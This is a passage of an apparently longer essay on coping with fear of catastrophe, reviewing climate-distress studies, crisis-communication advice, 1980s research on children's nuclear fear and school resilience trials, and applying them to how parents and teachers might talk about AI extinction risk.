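Some people think it is a mistake to relieve despair too quickly. In the late 1970s, Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism and an antinuclear activist, began running group workshops on despair for people who feared nuclear war and the destruction of nature. The method, which she later called the Work That Reconnects, has four stages. People start with what they are grateful for, then tell one another about their grief, anger and fear for the world. Next they try to see themselves as part of a larger living whole, and finally they decide what to do.

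Macy believed that people who seem apathetic are often suppressing their pain, and that suppressing it takes energy they could put into action. On her view, expressing it with others would make them more active. She also objected to treating grief for the world as a symptom of private trouble. Valentine believes nearly the opposite, that people can mistake old private pain for fear for the world. Both claims are hard to disprove because they are about hidden feelings.

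Good tests of the workshops are hard to find. The closest is *Effects of a Novel Psychosocial Climate Resilience Course on Climate Distress* (2025), which evaluates a ten-week course at eight University of California campuses. One exercise in the course, taken from Macy, asked students to "Write a letter to the planet, acknowledging the devastation, expressing your sorrow". It also asked them to look for strength and list what they would do.

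The students meditated, talked in small groups, watched interviews with climate leaders, spent at least one class outdoors and did a climate project together. The course drew partly on the acceptance-based approach that Ruby uses. About 190 students enrolled in the spring of 2024, and 150 completed the first survey.

By the end of the course, the students were less distressed about the climate, less lonely and more confident that they could work with others on a local problem. They also did more to raise awareness. Among the smaller number who answered again five months later, distress was still lower. But the course didn't reduce the harm that matters most, which is how much climate anxiety impaired their concentration, work and relationships.

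Students became less likely to think that humanity was doomed, but also less likely to think that humanity would make the changes needed to prevent a catastrophe. They seem to have felt better without becoming more optimistic about what people would do. If so, the course helped them cope more than it reassured them.

The course had no comparison group, so any improvement may have had other causes. In Benoit and colleagues' trial, anxiety scores fell within minutes even among teenagers who had watched a video about a book, perhaps because people answer differently the second time. Students who choose a course on climate resilience may be looking for a way to feel better, and some would have found one without it. Even if the course worked, nobody could tell how much Macy's letter contributed.

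### Feeling worse before feeling better

Campaigners often say that action is the best cure for despair. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026) followed 241 people aged 16 to 35 in the UK for a year, including 151 self-described environmental activists or volunteers and 90 people from the general population.

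After six months, adjusting for starting levels, the activists and volunteers had higher wellbeing, felt more connected to other people and were more hopeful than the comparison group. They were also more distressed about climate change. By twelve months that had reversed, and their combined score for climate distress and impairment had fallen relative to the comparison group, to below the level expected if nothing had changed. Their wellbeing was still higher.

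Many participants treated their climate distress as a reason to act, though a psychologist who had checked only that distress at six months might have told them to quit. One participant said "when I'm angry I will fight back", while someone in the comparison group said "I feel like I can't do anything to help".

The study can't show that activism caused these changes. The activists had chosen activism and were already involved when the study began, so Thompson and colleagues didn't measure what happens when someone starts. Almost half of the participants had also dropped out by the final survey. The researchers adjusted for differences in age, income and other background between those who stayed and those who left, but that wouldn't correct for burnout, which might well lead an activist to ignore an email about a survey on activism.

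Still, a campaign that recruits frightened people should probably tell them that they may feel worse for a while, and it should not present action as a treatment. *Scoping review* (2026), an overview of research on young people's climate anxiety, notes that acting on the problem can protect mental health, but that anxiety may persist for as long as the threat does. *Disrupting the Climate Distress Cascade*, a Canadian survey study, suggests that encouraging group action may take more than lowering distress or building individual resilience.

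### When help fails

Help that seems kind can have no effect or make people feel worse. Trigger warnings tell people that upsetting material is coming so that they can prepare themselves. In experiments, people who got a warning have generally found the material about as upsetting as people who didn't, and they have felt more anxious while waiting for it. Knowing that the material was coming didn't teach them how to cope with it.

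Psychological debriefing, a more serious case, was meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. A counselor would meet the victim of an accident or assault once, usually within days, and ask for a detailed account of what had happened and how it felt. Randomized trials found that a single session didn't prevent the disorder, and in a few of them people who had been debriefed did worse in the long run than those who hadn't. One possible explanation is that most people recover from a shock without help, and making them relive it too soon interferes with that recovery. Health authorities now advise against offering debriefing routinely.

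The findings on debriefing are a reason for some caution about Duleba's grieving exercise, which involves vividly picturing a lost future. Her exercise differs from debriefing in important ways, since her readers choose when to do it, can stop whenever they like, and are grieving over something that hasn't happened. Macy's workshops also ask people to dwell on pain, but in a group and with a later stage for deciding what to do. Neither the exercise nor the workshops have been shown to harm anyone, but debriefing also seemed harmless and humane until researchers compared people who got it with people who didn't.

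Talking about a frightening subject doesn't necessarily do harm. A small trial with elementary school children, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention*, found that sessions on climate change didn't increase anxiety, but reduced it no more than the comparison condition did. Anxiety fell in both groups, so without the comparison the program would have appeared to reduce it.

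### What crisis communicators tell officials

People who advise governments during epidemics and disasters have faced the same question in practice. In its training manual on crisis and emergency risk communication, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises officials to be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, show respect and promote action. It also advises them to admit what they don't know and to give people something useful to do, partly because acting restores a sense of control.

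Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard, two American consultants on risk communication, are best known for warning against over-reassurance. An official who says everything is under control loses the public's trust if things get worse, and people who sense they aren't hearing the whole truth may become more frightened. Sandman and Lanard would let people be afraid, because they regard an early burst of worry, in which people read too much news and take precautions they don't need yet, as a normal way of adjusting to a new danger. An official who ridicules this worry makes people feel alone with their fear.

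These advisers see no need to choose between frightening people and helping them cope. They would tell people the bad news, say that fear is a natural response, and then say what to do. Their advice rests mostly on experience and case studies, not on trials. It also assumes that officials know what people should do, such as boil their water, but nobody has a remedy that certain for superintelligence.

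Sociologists have studied survivors of fires, earthquakes and bombings since the 1950s and found that mass panic, in which people flee with no thought for anyone else, is rare. Strangers usually help one another. When the World Trade Center was attacked in 2001, most people who could reach the stairs went down them in an orderly way. Officials often hold back bad news because they expect the public to panic, but a more common problem is that people take too long to leave. People are most likely to flee in panic when they think they are trapped and the last way out is closing.

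This research is a good argument against hiding the danger from AI to keep the public calm. It is less helpful for understanding what happens after the first few hours. A person who evacuates a burning building is soon safe or dead, while someone who believes that AI may kill everyone within ten years has to go to work the next day. The condition that makes flight more likely still matters here, because "we are all going to die and nothing can stop it" describes that kind of trap.

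### Wording a warning about AI

The climate research counts most clearly against reassuring and defeatist messages. Reassurance, such as "Scientists are making progress, so don't lose hope", may reduce motivation along with fear. Defeatist messages, such as "It's probably too late, and nobody in power cares", leave people with nothing to do. A single defeatist message may do little harm, since the defeatist video didn't reduce teenagers' intentions to act, but there is little reason to expect it to do any good.

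A better message might read: "AI could kill everyone within our lifetimes, and nobody yet knows how to prevent it. If that frightens you, there is nothing wrong with you. Governments can stop the race, and here is how to reach your representative. A group near you meets on Thursdays to work on it. You don't have to think about it for the rest of the evening."

The evidence for these sentences varies widely. The first avoids false comfort, as Hornsey and Fielding's results suggest it should. The second follows the crisis communicators and *Scoping review*, which recommends treating such feelings as "valid responses to a real threat", but this is expert advice rather than a trial result. The third has the most support, from the experiments on fear and efficacy and from two small tests with climate messages. The evidence for the fourth comes from the California course and from Thompson and colleagues'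 activists, who may have differed from other people to begin with.

Critics would object most to the last sentence, which also has the least evidence behind it. No published trial appears to have tested any coping message about AI extinction, let alone one that gives people permission to stop thinking about it. Lindhe and colleagues' trial suggests that a person can feel much better without giving up on a cause, but it tested eight weeks with a therapist, which is very different from reading a sentence at the end of a post.

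A small loss of motivation could matter. In the earlier example, with a 20% risk of extinction, coping help did more harm than good if it made a warning 8% less effective. Suppose that 10% of people who read a plain warning would contact a politician, and that adding the last sentence reduced this to 9.2%. Researchers would need about 21,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the drop. That is a large sample, but the 63-country climate experiment had more than 59,000 participants.

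## What to tell children: nuclear fear in the 1980s and AI fear in 2026

Almost three weeks after Coxon resigned, CNN reported on parents who had read the extinction warnings and thought at once of their children. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington, who had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye at school when she saw the posts on her phone and stopped on the sidewalk. Kinder had started an organization that studies AI's effects on jobs, so she already knew how disruptive the technology could be, but she said, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

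*Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish article about Kinder and other parents, also describes Liz Black, a writer who lives near Philadelphia. Black thought for a long time about climate change before she decided to have a child. She didn't think about superintelligence when her son was born three and a half years ago, but now she can't stop thinking about it. Another mother, from North Carolina, traveled to Washington to tell her representatives about her fears. Kinder would like mothers to organize, perhaps under the name "Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk".

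These are adults' fears, and small children don't read about them on X. Mowshowitz's test is whether the other person would want to know, and by that test a parent of a small child often doesn't need to bring up the risk. Older children will hear about it from friends or on their phones, and some will ask a parent who is as frightened as they are.

### Talking about it without dwelling on it

Less than two weeks before Coxon resigned, a Seattle-area parent wrote to an advice column about a 12-year-old daughter who worried a lot about climate change and AI. The parent was worried too, and didn't want to say that everything was fine or to follow the girl "into the dark". The psychologist who replied in ParentMap's *My Daughter Is Scared of the Future. So Am I* (2026) had seen such talks go wrong. One mother and her 12-year-old son spent an hour looking up ocean warming and getting sad together.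 The mother thought it was one of their best conversations ever, but the next three months were their worst ever because they couldn't stop returning to the subject.

When people go over a problem together again and again without getting anywhere, psychologists call it co-rumination. Research on mothers and adolescents links it to closer relationships but also to more anxiety and depression. Anxious children may start more of these conversations, so the link doesn't prove that the conversations cause the anxiety or depression.

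The column recommends talking for perhaps twenty minutes and then doing something else, such as taking a walk, writing to a member of Congress or playing a board game. The activity doesn't have to match the size of the problem. Parents should also watch how they behave when they are scared, because that teaches children how to react to danger.

While they talk, the parent should admit that the thought is scary and add something like "I know you can handle hard thoughts". Combining acknowledgment with confidence in the child comes from SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions), a program that treats children's anxiety by training their parents. In a clinical trial, the program worked as well as individual cognitive behavioral therapy, but it gives parents much more training than this one piece of advice.

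Clinicians quoted in Child Mind Institute's *Kids and Climate Anxiety* give nearly the same advice about the climate. Jennifer Louie, a psychologist, thinks a realistic fear needs a little more validation than other fears, so that children know "they're not making it up". Grace Berman, a social worker, says much of children's anxiety is fear that they won't be able to deal with the anxious feelings, so she wants parents to show that they believe in the child's bravery.

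None of this answers a child who asks whether AI is going to kill everyone. A parent could say "I know you can handle hard thoughts" whether the danger was real or imaginary, and a persistent 12-year-old will notice. A parent who puts the risk at 20% could say, "Some people who know a lot about AI think it could happen, and others think it won't. I think it probably won't, but I'm worried enough that I wrote to our senator. Fixing it isn't your job, and you can always ask me about it." A parent who puts the risk at 70% would have to leave out "I think it probably won't", but the rest would still be true.

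Younger children need to be told less. ParentMap's psychologist explains that at around 12, children become able to think abstractly and hypothetically, and can then follow one "what if" to the next. A six-year-old who has overheard something is probably more afraid of dying or of losing her parents than of the end of humanity, and may mostly want to know who will look after her. Her parents can tell her that they will, and that a lot of grown-ups are working to keep people safe, which is true whatever the risk is.

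Other writers direct parents' attention elsewhere. Another ParentMap column mentions Hinton's and Bengio's warnings but tells parents to think first about what their child is doing with chatbots in the bedroom. That seems like the right priority, since parents can do a lot about chatbot use but very little about superintelligence. Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, worry that people are so consumed by what might go wrong that they miss "what is beginning to go right". Bernard and McNall (2026), in *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, want schools and parents to help children feel at ease with the technology. The last two suggestions suit parents who think the danger is small, but other parents would be giving reassurance they don't believe, and a child who finds out may not ask them again.

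### Bert the Turtle

American schools have tried before to prepare children calmly for a catastrophe, when schools across the country held drills for an atomic attack. *Duck and Cover*, a 1951 film made for the government's civil-defense agency, features a cartoon turtle named Bert who ducks into his shell at the first sign of danger. Children in the film drop under their desks and cover their necks, and a family on a picnic hides under its tablecloth. The narrator compares the atomic bomb to fires, car accidents and other dangers people prepare for, and warns that the flash can burn worse than a terrible sunburn.

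The film was calm and gave children something to do, which is roughly what crisis communicators recommend. Critics objected that it made nuclear war look survivable. A child who has practiced surviving an atomic bomb under a tablecloth may think of nuclear war as something like bad weather. Her parents may too, and they would then have less reason to demand that governments prevent it. In New York, protesters refused to take shelter during the annual civil-defense drill. In 1960, two young mothers, Mary Sharmat and Janice Smith, helped bring several hundred protesters to City Hall Park, some with their children. The government held the last national drill in 1961.

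But some of the advice was sound. The flash of a nuclear explosion arrives instantly, but the blast takes more than ten seconds to travel three miles, and curious people may go to the window in that time. At that distance from a bomb like the one that destroyed Hiroshima, getting under a desk could save a child from flying glass. When a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, a teacher named Yulia Karbysheva saw the flash and told her 44 students to get under their desks. The windows broke and the glass missed all the students, but Karbysheva, who had stayed standing, was badly cut.

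Hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, greatly enlarged the area where ducking was useless, but the advice could still have helped people farther away. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be far enough away for a drill to help, so all the criticisms of Bert the Turtle, the cartoon character who taught children to duck and cover, would apply to an extinction drill.

### How afraid children were

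In the early 1960s the psychologist Sibylle Escalona asked several hundred children how the world might be different in ten years. Most of them brought up war, though she hadn't mentioned it. Interest in the subject then faded until the arms race sped up again. Between 1978 and 1980, two Harvard psychiatrists, William Beardslee and John Mack, gave questionnaires to 1,151 students in several American cities. They asked, among other things, whether nuclear advances had affected the students' plans for marriage, children and the future. Many of the answers were bleak, and some students doubted that they would have a future.

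Beardslee and Mack published the survey in 1982, and it drew a lot of attention and some deserved criticism. They hadn't chosen the students at random, so nobody could tell how typical the answers were. The questions were also leading. A teenager given a page of questions about nuclear weapons can see what the researchers care about, and it is hard to reply that you never think about the subject.

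Robert Coles, another Harvard psychiatrist, had spent decades talking with children in their homes, and he thought such surveys exaggerated how widespread the fear was. In his experience, the children who talked about the bomb tended to have well-off parents active in the antinuclear movement, while poor children had more immediate worries. But Coles hadn't drawn a random sample either, and a child who doesn't mention a fear to a visiting psychiatrist may still have it.

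Later researchers dealt with both problems. John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor gave about 900 students in California a list of twenty possible worries that included nuclear war. Nuclear war ranked near the top, though below the death of a parent. In Finland, researchers asked a national sample of 12- to 18-year-olds to name their main hopes and fears, without suggesting any, and war was the most common fear. Eric Chivian and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 teenagers in Maryland and two regions of the Soviet Union in 1986 and found nuclear war was a major worry in both countries.

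The best American figures come from national surveys of high school seniors. In the results ParentMap's psychologist cites, from 1975 to 1984, between a fifth and a third of seniors expected nuclear or biological destruction to cut their lives short. (A similar share of voters told The Argument that AI was likely to cause human extinction.) The share of seniors who said they often worried about nuclear war rose from less than a tenth in the mid-1970s to nearly a third in 1982.

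So Beardslee and Mack were right that many young people were afraid, although their own survey couldn't show it. Those seniors are now in their sixties, and most presumably finished school, found jobs and had families despite what they had told the pollsters. But the surveys, like the polls about AI, don't show how many teenagers were losing sleep or had given up on school.

### Whether schools should have kept quiet

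In 1983, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, published *Choices*, a course on conflict and nuclear war for junior high schools. Supporters of such lessons argued that children were already afraid, and that if adults said nothing, children would face the fear alone and might conclude that nobody was trying to prevent a war. Critics answered that the lessons themselves frightened children and recruited them to their teachers' politics. The psychologist Joseph Adelson and the education scholar Chester Finn made that case in their 1985 article "Terrorizing Children".

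Supporters of such courses could cite the surveys that hadn't prompted children to mention war, since few of those children had taken one. Children would have heard about nuclear war even if their schools hadn't discussed it. Finnish adolescents learned about it mostly from the mass media, according to research cited in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004). In some surveys, teenagers who discussed nuclear war more often were more worried but also more confident that people could prevent it.

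Critics could cite Coles's interviews, which suggested that children learned the fear from adults who talked about it. They could also point out that worry rose in the early 1980s along with antinuclear campaigns and news coverage. But tension between the United States and the Soviet Union rose in the same years, so children had more to fear whether or not anyone gave them lessons about nuclear war.

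Researchers also disagreed about whether worrying about nuclear war was unhealthy. Some argued that it went with good mental health, perhaps because it takes some maturity to care about the world. Others found that fearful teenagers were more distressed in general. Nearly all of this evidence came from asking people once. Finding out whether silence or discussion frightened children more would have required giving lessons about nuclear war to randomly chosen classes and not to others, which hardly anyone did.

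Both sides were probably thinking of real children, some lonely because no adult would talk about the bomb and others unable to sleep because their parents talked about it every night. Research on co-rumination suggests that how long the conversation lasts and what direction it takes matter more than whether it happens.

### Five years later in Finland

Poikolainen and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had followed frightened teenagers over time. They surveyed students at ten Finnish high schools in the six weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991, when nuclear war seemed more likely than usual. The students, who were about 17, reported how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. Of these students, 47% agreed to take part in a follow-up, and 92% of that group answered a second questionnaire in 1995. The researchers excluded people who had used mental health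 services in 1991 or earlier, which left 626 people, 400 of them women.

The second questionnaire screened for common mental disorders such as anxiety and depression. A high score suggests a disorder but isn't a diagnosis.

| How often they feared nuclear war in 1990–91 | Number of people | High score in 1995 | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 |
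| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 |

The odds ratio compares each group's odds of a high score with the odds for people who never feared nuclear war. (The paper's abstract gives 2.05 for the most fearful group.) Doubling the odds isn't quite the same as doubling the risk, and in the raw figures the most fearful group's risk was about 1.7 times as high. Chance could explain the middle group's result but is unlikely to explain the result for the most fearful group, whose true odds ratio was plausibly between 1.26 and 3.21.

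The fear came years before the high scores, so it might have caused them, but an anxious temperament could have caused both. Poikolainen and colleagues adjusted for temperament and found that a general tendency to be anxious predicted later trouble better than fear of nuclear war did. The most anxious group had about 4.5 times the least anxious group's odds of later trouble. Questionnaires measure temperament imperfectly, so some of the apparent effect of nuclear fear may still be general anxiety.

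Poikolainen and colleagues doubted that they had missed any important factor, because adjusting for the ones they had measured lowered the odds ratio only from 2.27 to 2.01. The small drop is slightly reassuring, but it can't rule out factors they didn't measure. They concluded that frequent fear of nuclear war could be either a cause of later disorders or a sign of an existing vulnerability, and that it deserved serious attention either way.

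Even if the fear caused the whole difference, it wouldn't explain most of the mental illness. In the raw figures, 59 of the 141 most fearful students later had high scores. At the rate for students who never feared nuclear war, about 34 would have, so the fear would account for about 25 of the study's 194 cases. Most of the people with high scores in 1995 had feared nuclear war rarely or never.

The war in Ukraine revived fear of nuclear war, and researchers again linked that fear to poor mental health. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, found that it was associated with somewhat higher odds of probable depression among adults. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* reports a similar link among Czech university students. Nearly a quarter of those students had begun preparing for a nuclear accident, for example by looking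 for a shelter or stockpiling food. Both surveys measured fear and mental health at the same time, so depression may have made people more fearful.

For a parent, it may not matter much which came first. If a 15-year-old brings up AI every few days, it makes sense to ask how she is sleeping and what else she is worried about. Poikolainen and colleagues likewise advise clinicians to ask patients about their fears, and suggest telling them that media coverage tends to exaggerate the risks. That is harder to say honestly about AI, because some of the people who build it give the most frightening estimates.

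### Teaching everyone to cope

Parents can watch their own children, but a school might prefer to teach coping skills to all its pupils before any of them struggle. Some experts who answered Elon University's questionnaire hoped schools would do something like this under the name "existential literacy". Two large trials of emotional skills lessons had discouraging results, although neither was about AI.

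The MYRIAD trial, published in 2022, involved more than 8,000 British students aged 11 to 14. Researchers randomly assigned schools either to teach ten lessons of mindfulness, the practice of noticing thoughts and feelings without reacting to them, or to continue their usual lessons on social and emotional skills. A year later, the students taught mindfulness were no better off in wellbeing, behavior or risk of depression, and they did slightly worse on a few other measures, including hyperactivity. A further analysis suggested that the lessons were a poor choice for students who already had symptoms of mental illness, presumably the ones a school most wants to help.

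The trial shows what happens when schools teach mindfulness to thousands of young teenagers who didn't ask for it. Most of the students hardly ever practiced at home, so the results don't show that mindfulness is useless to people who practice it.

WISE Teens, an Australian program, taught skills from dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment developed for people who have great difficulty managing their emotions. Researchers studied more than 1,000 young teenagers, comparing students who took eight weekly lessons with others who had their normal classes. Just after the course, those who had taken it reported more depression and anxiety than the others and worse relationships with their parents. Some of the harm had faded six months later, but their relationships with their parents were still worse.

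Doctors call this iatrogenic harm, meaning harm caused by an intervention meant to help. Nobody knows exactly why it happened. Lessons about difficult feelings may lead contented students to look for such feelings in themselves and take ordinary sadness more seriously. Struggling students may need far more help than a weekly class can give, and may not want to think about their problems among classmates. The effects in both trials were small, and some school programs have done better, particularly those for students already at risk.

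### Lessons about AI

A course on coping with extinction could do more harm than either of these programs, because it would tell some students about the danger for the first time. Or it might do less harm, because it would answer a question many students already have. Without a trial, nobody can say which effect would be larger.

Suppose that 50 of a school's 1,000 students are losing sleep over AI. The school gives everyone a resilience course, which cures half of the 50 but makes 3% of the other 950 start losing sleep. The course has helped 25 students and harmed about 29. Offering it only to the 50 would have helped the same 25 and harmed none of the others. These numbers are invented, but when most people in a class are fine, a small risk to each of them can outweigh a large benefit to the few who aren't.

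Finding those 50 students isn't easy, since some frightened children hide their fear well and others would hate to be singled out. A school could start by telling parents and teachers to watch for signs such as lost sleep, falling grades or constant questions about the end of the world, and by letting students see a counselor without explaining why to a teacher. It could also teach parents some of the methods from SPACE. This would be cheaper than retraining the whole staff, and children who aren't worried wouldn't have to take part.

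Schools can still teach the subject. A science class can cover how developers train AI systems and why experts disagree about the danger, and a civics class can cover what governments could do about it. Teachers needn't ask students how they feel about dying. Schools also shouldn't use grieving exercises such as Duleba's, because a 13-year-old in a compulsory class can't easily refuse or stop.

Most teachers won't have a course to follow when the subject comes up. If a student asks in math class whether AI is going to kill everyone, the teacher could answer briefly before returning to the lesson: "Some experts are seriously worried about that and some aren't, and nobody knows for sure. People are working on it, and there are things governments can do. It's a good question, and we can talk about it after class if you want."
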